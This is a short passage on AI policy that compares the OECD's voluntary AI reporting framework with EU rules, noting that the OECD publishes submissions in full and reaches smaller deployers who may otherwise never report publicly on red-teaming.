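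The voluntary framework has some advantages over these laws. Much of the documentation under the EU rules goes to regulators, but the OECD publishes every submission in full. The laws also concentrate on a few very large developers. A Paris transport operator or a Korean school that uses someone else's model falls outside their rules on frontier testing, and the OECD form may be the only place where it reports publicly whether anyone has red-teamed its AI.
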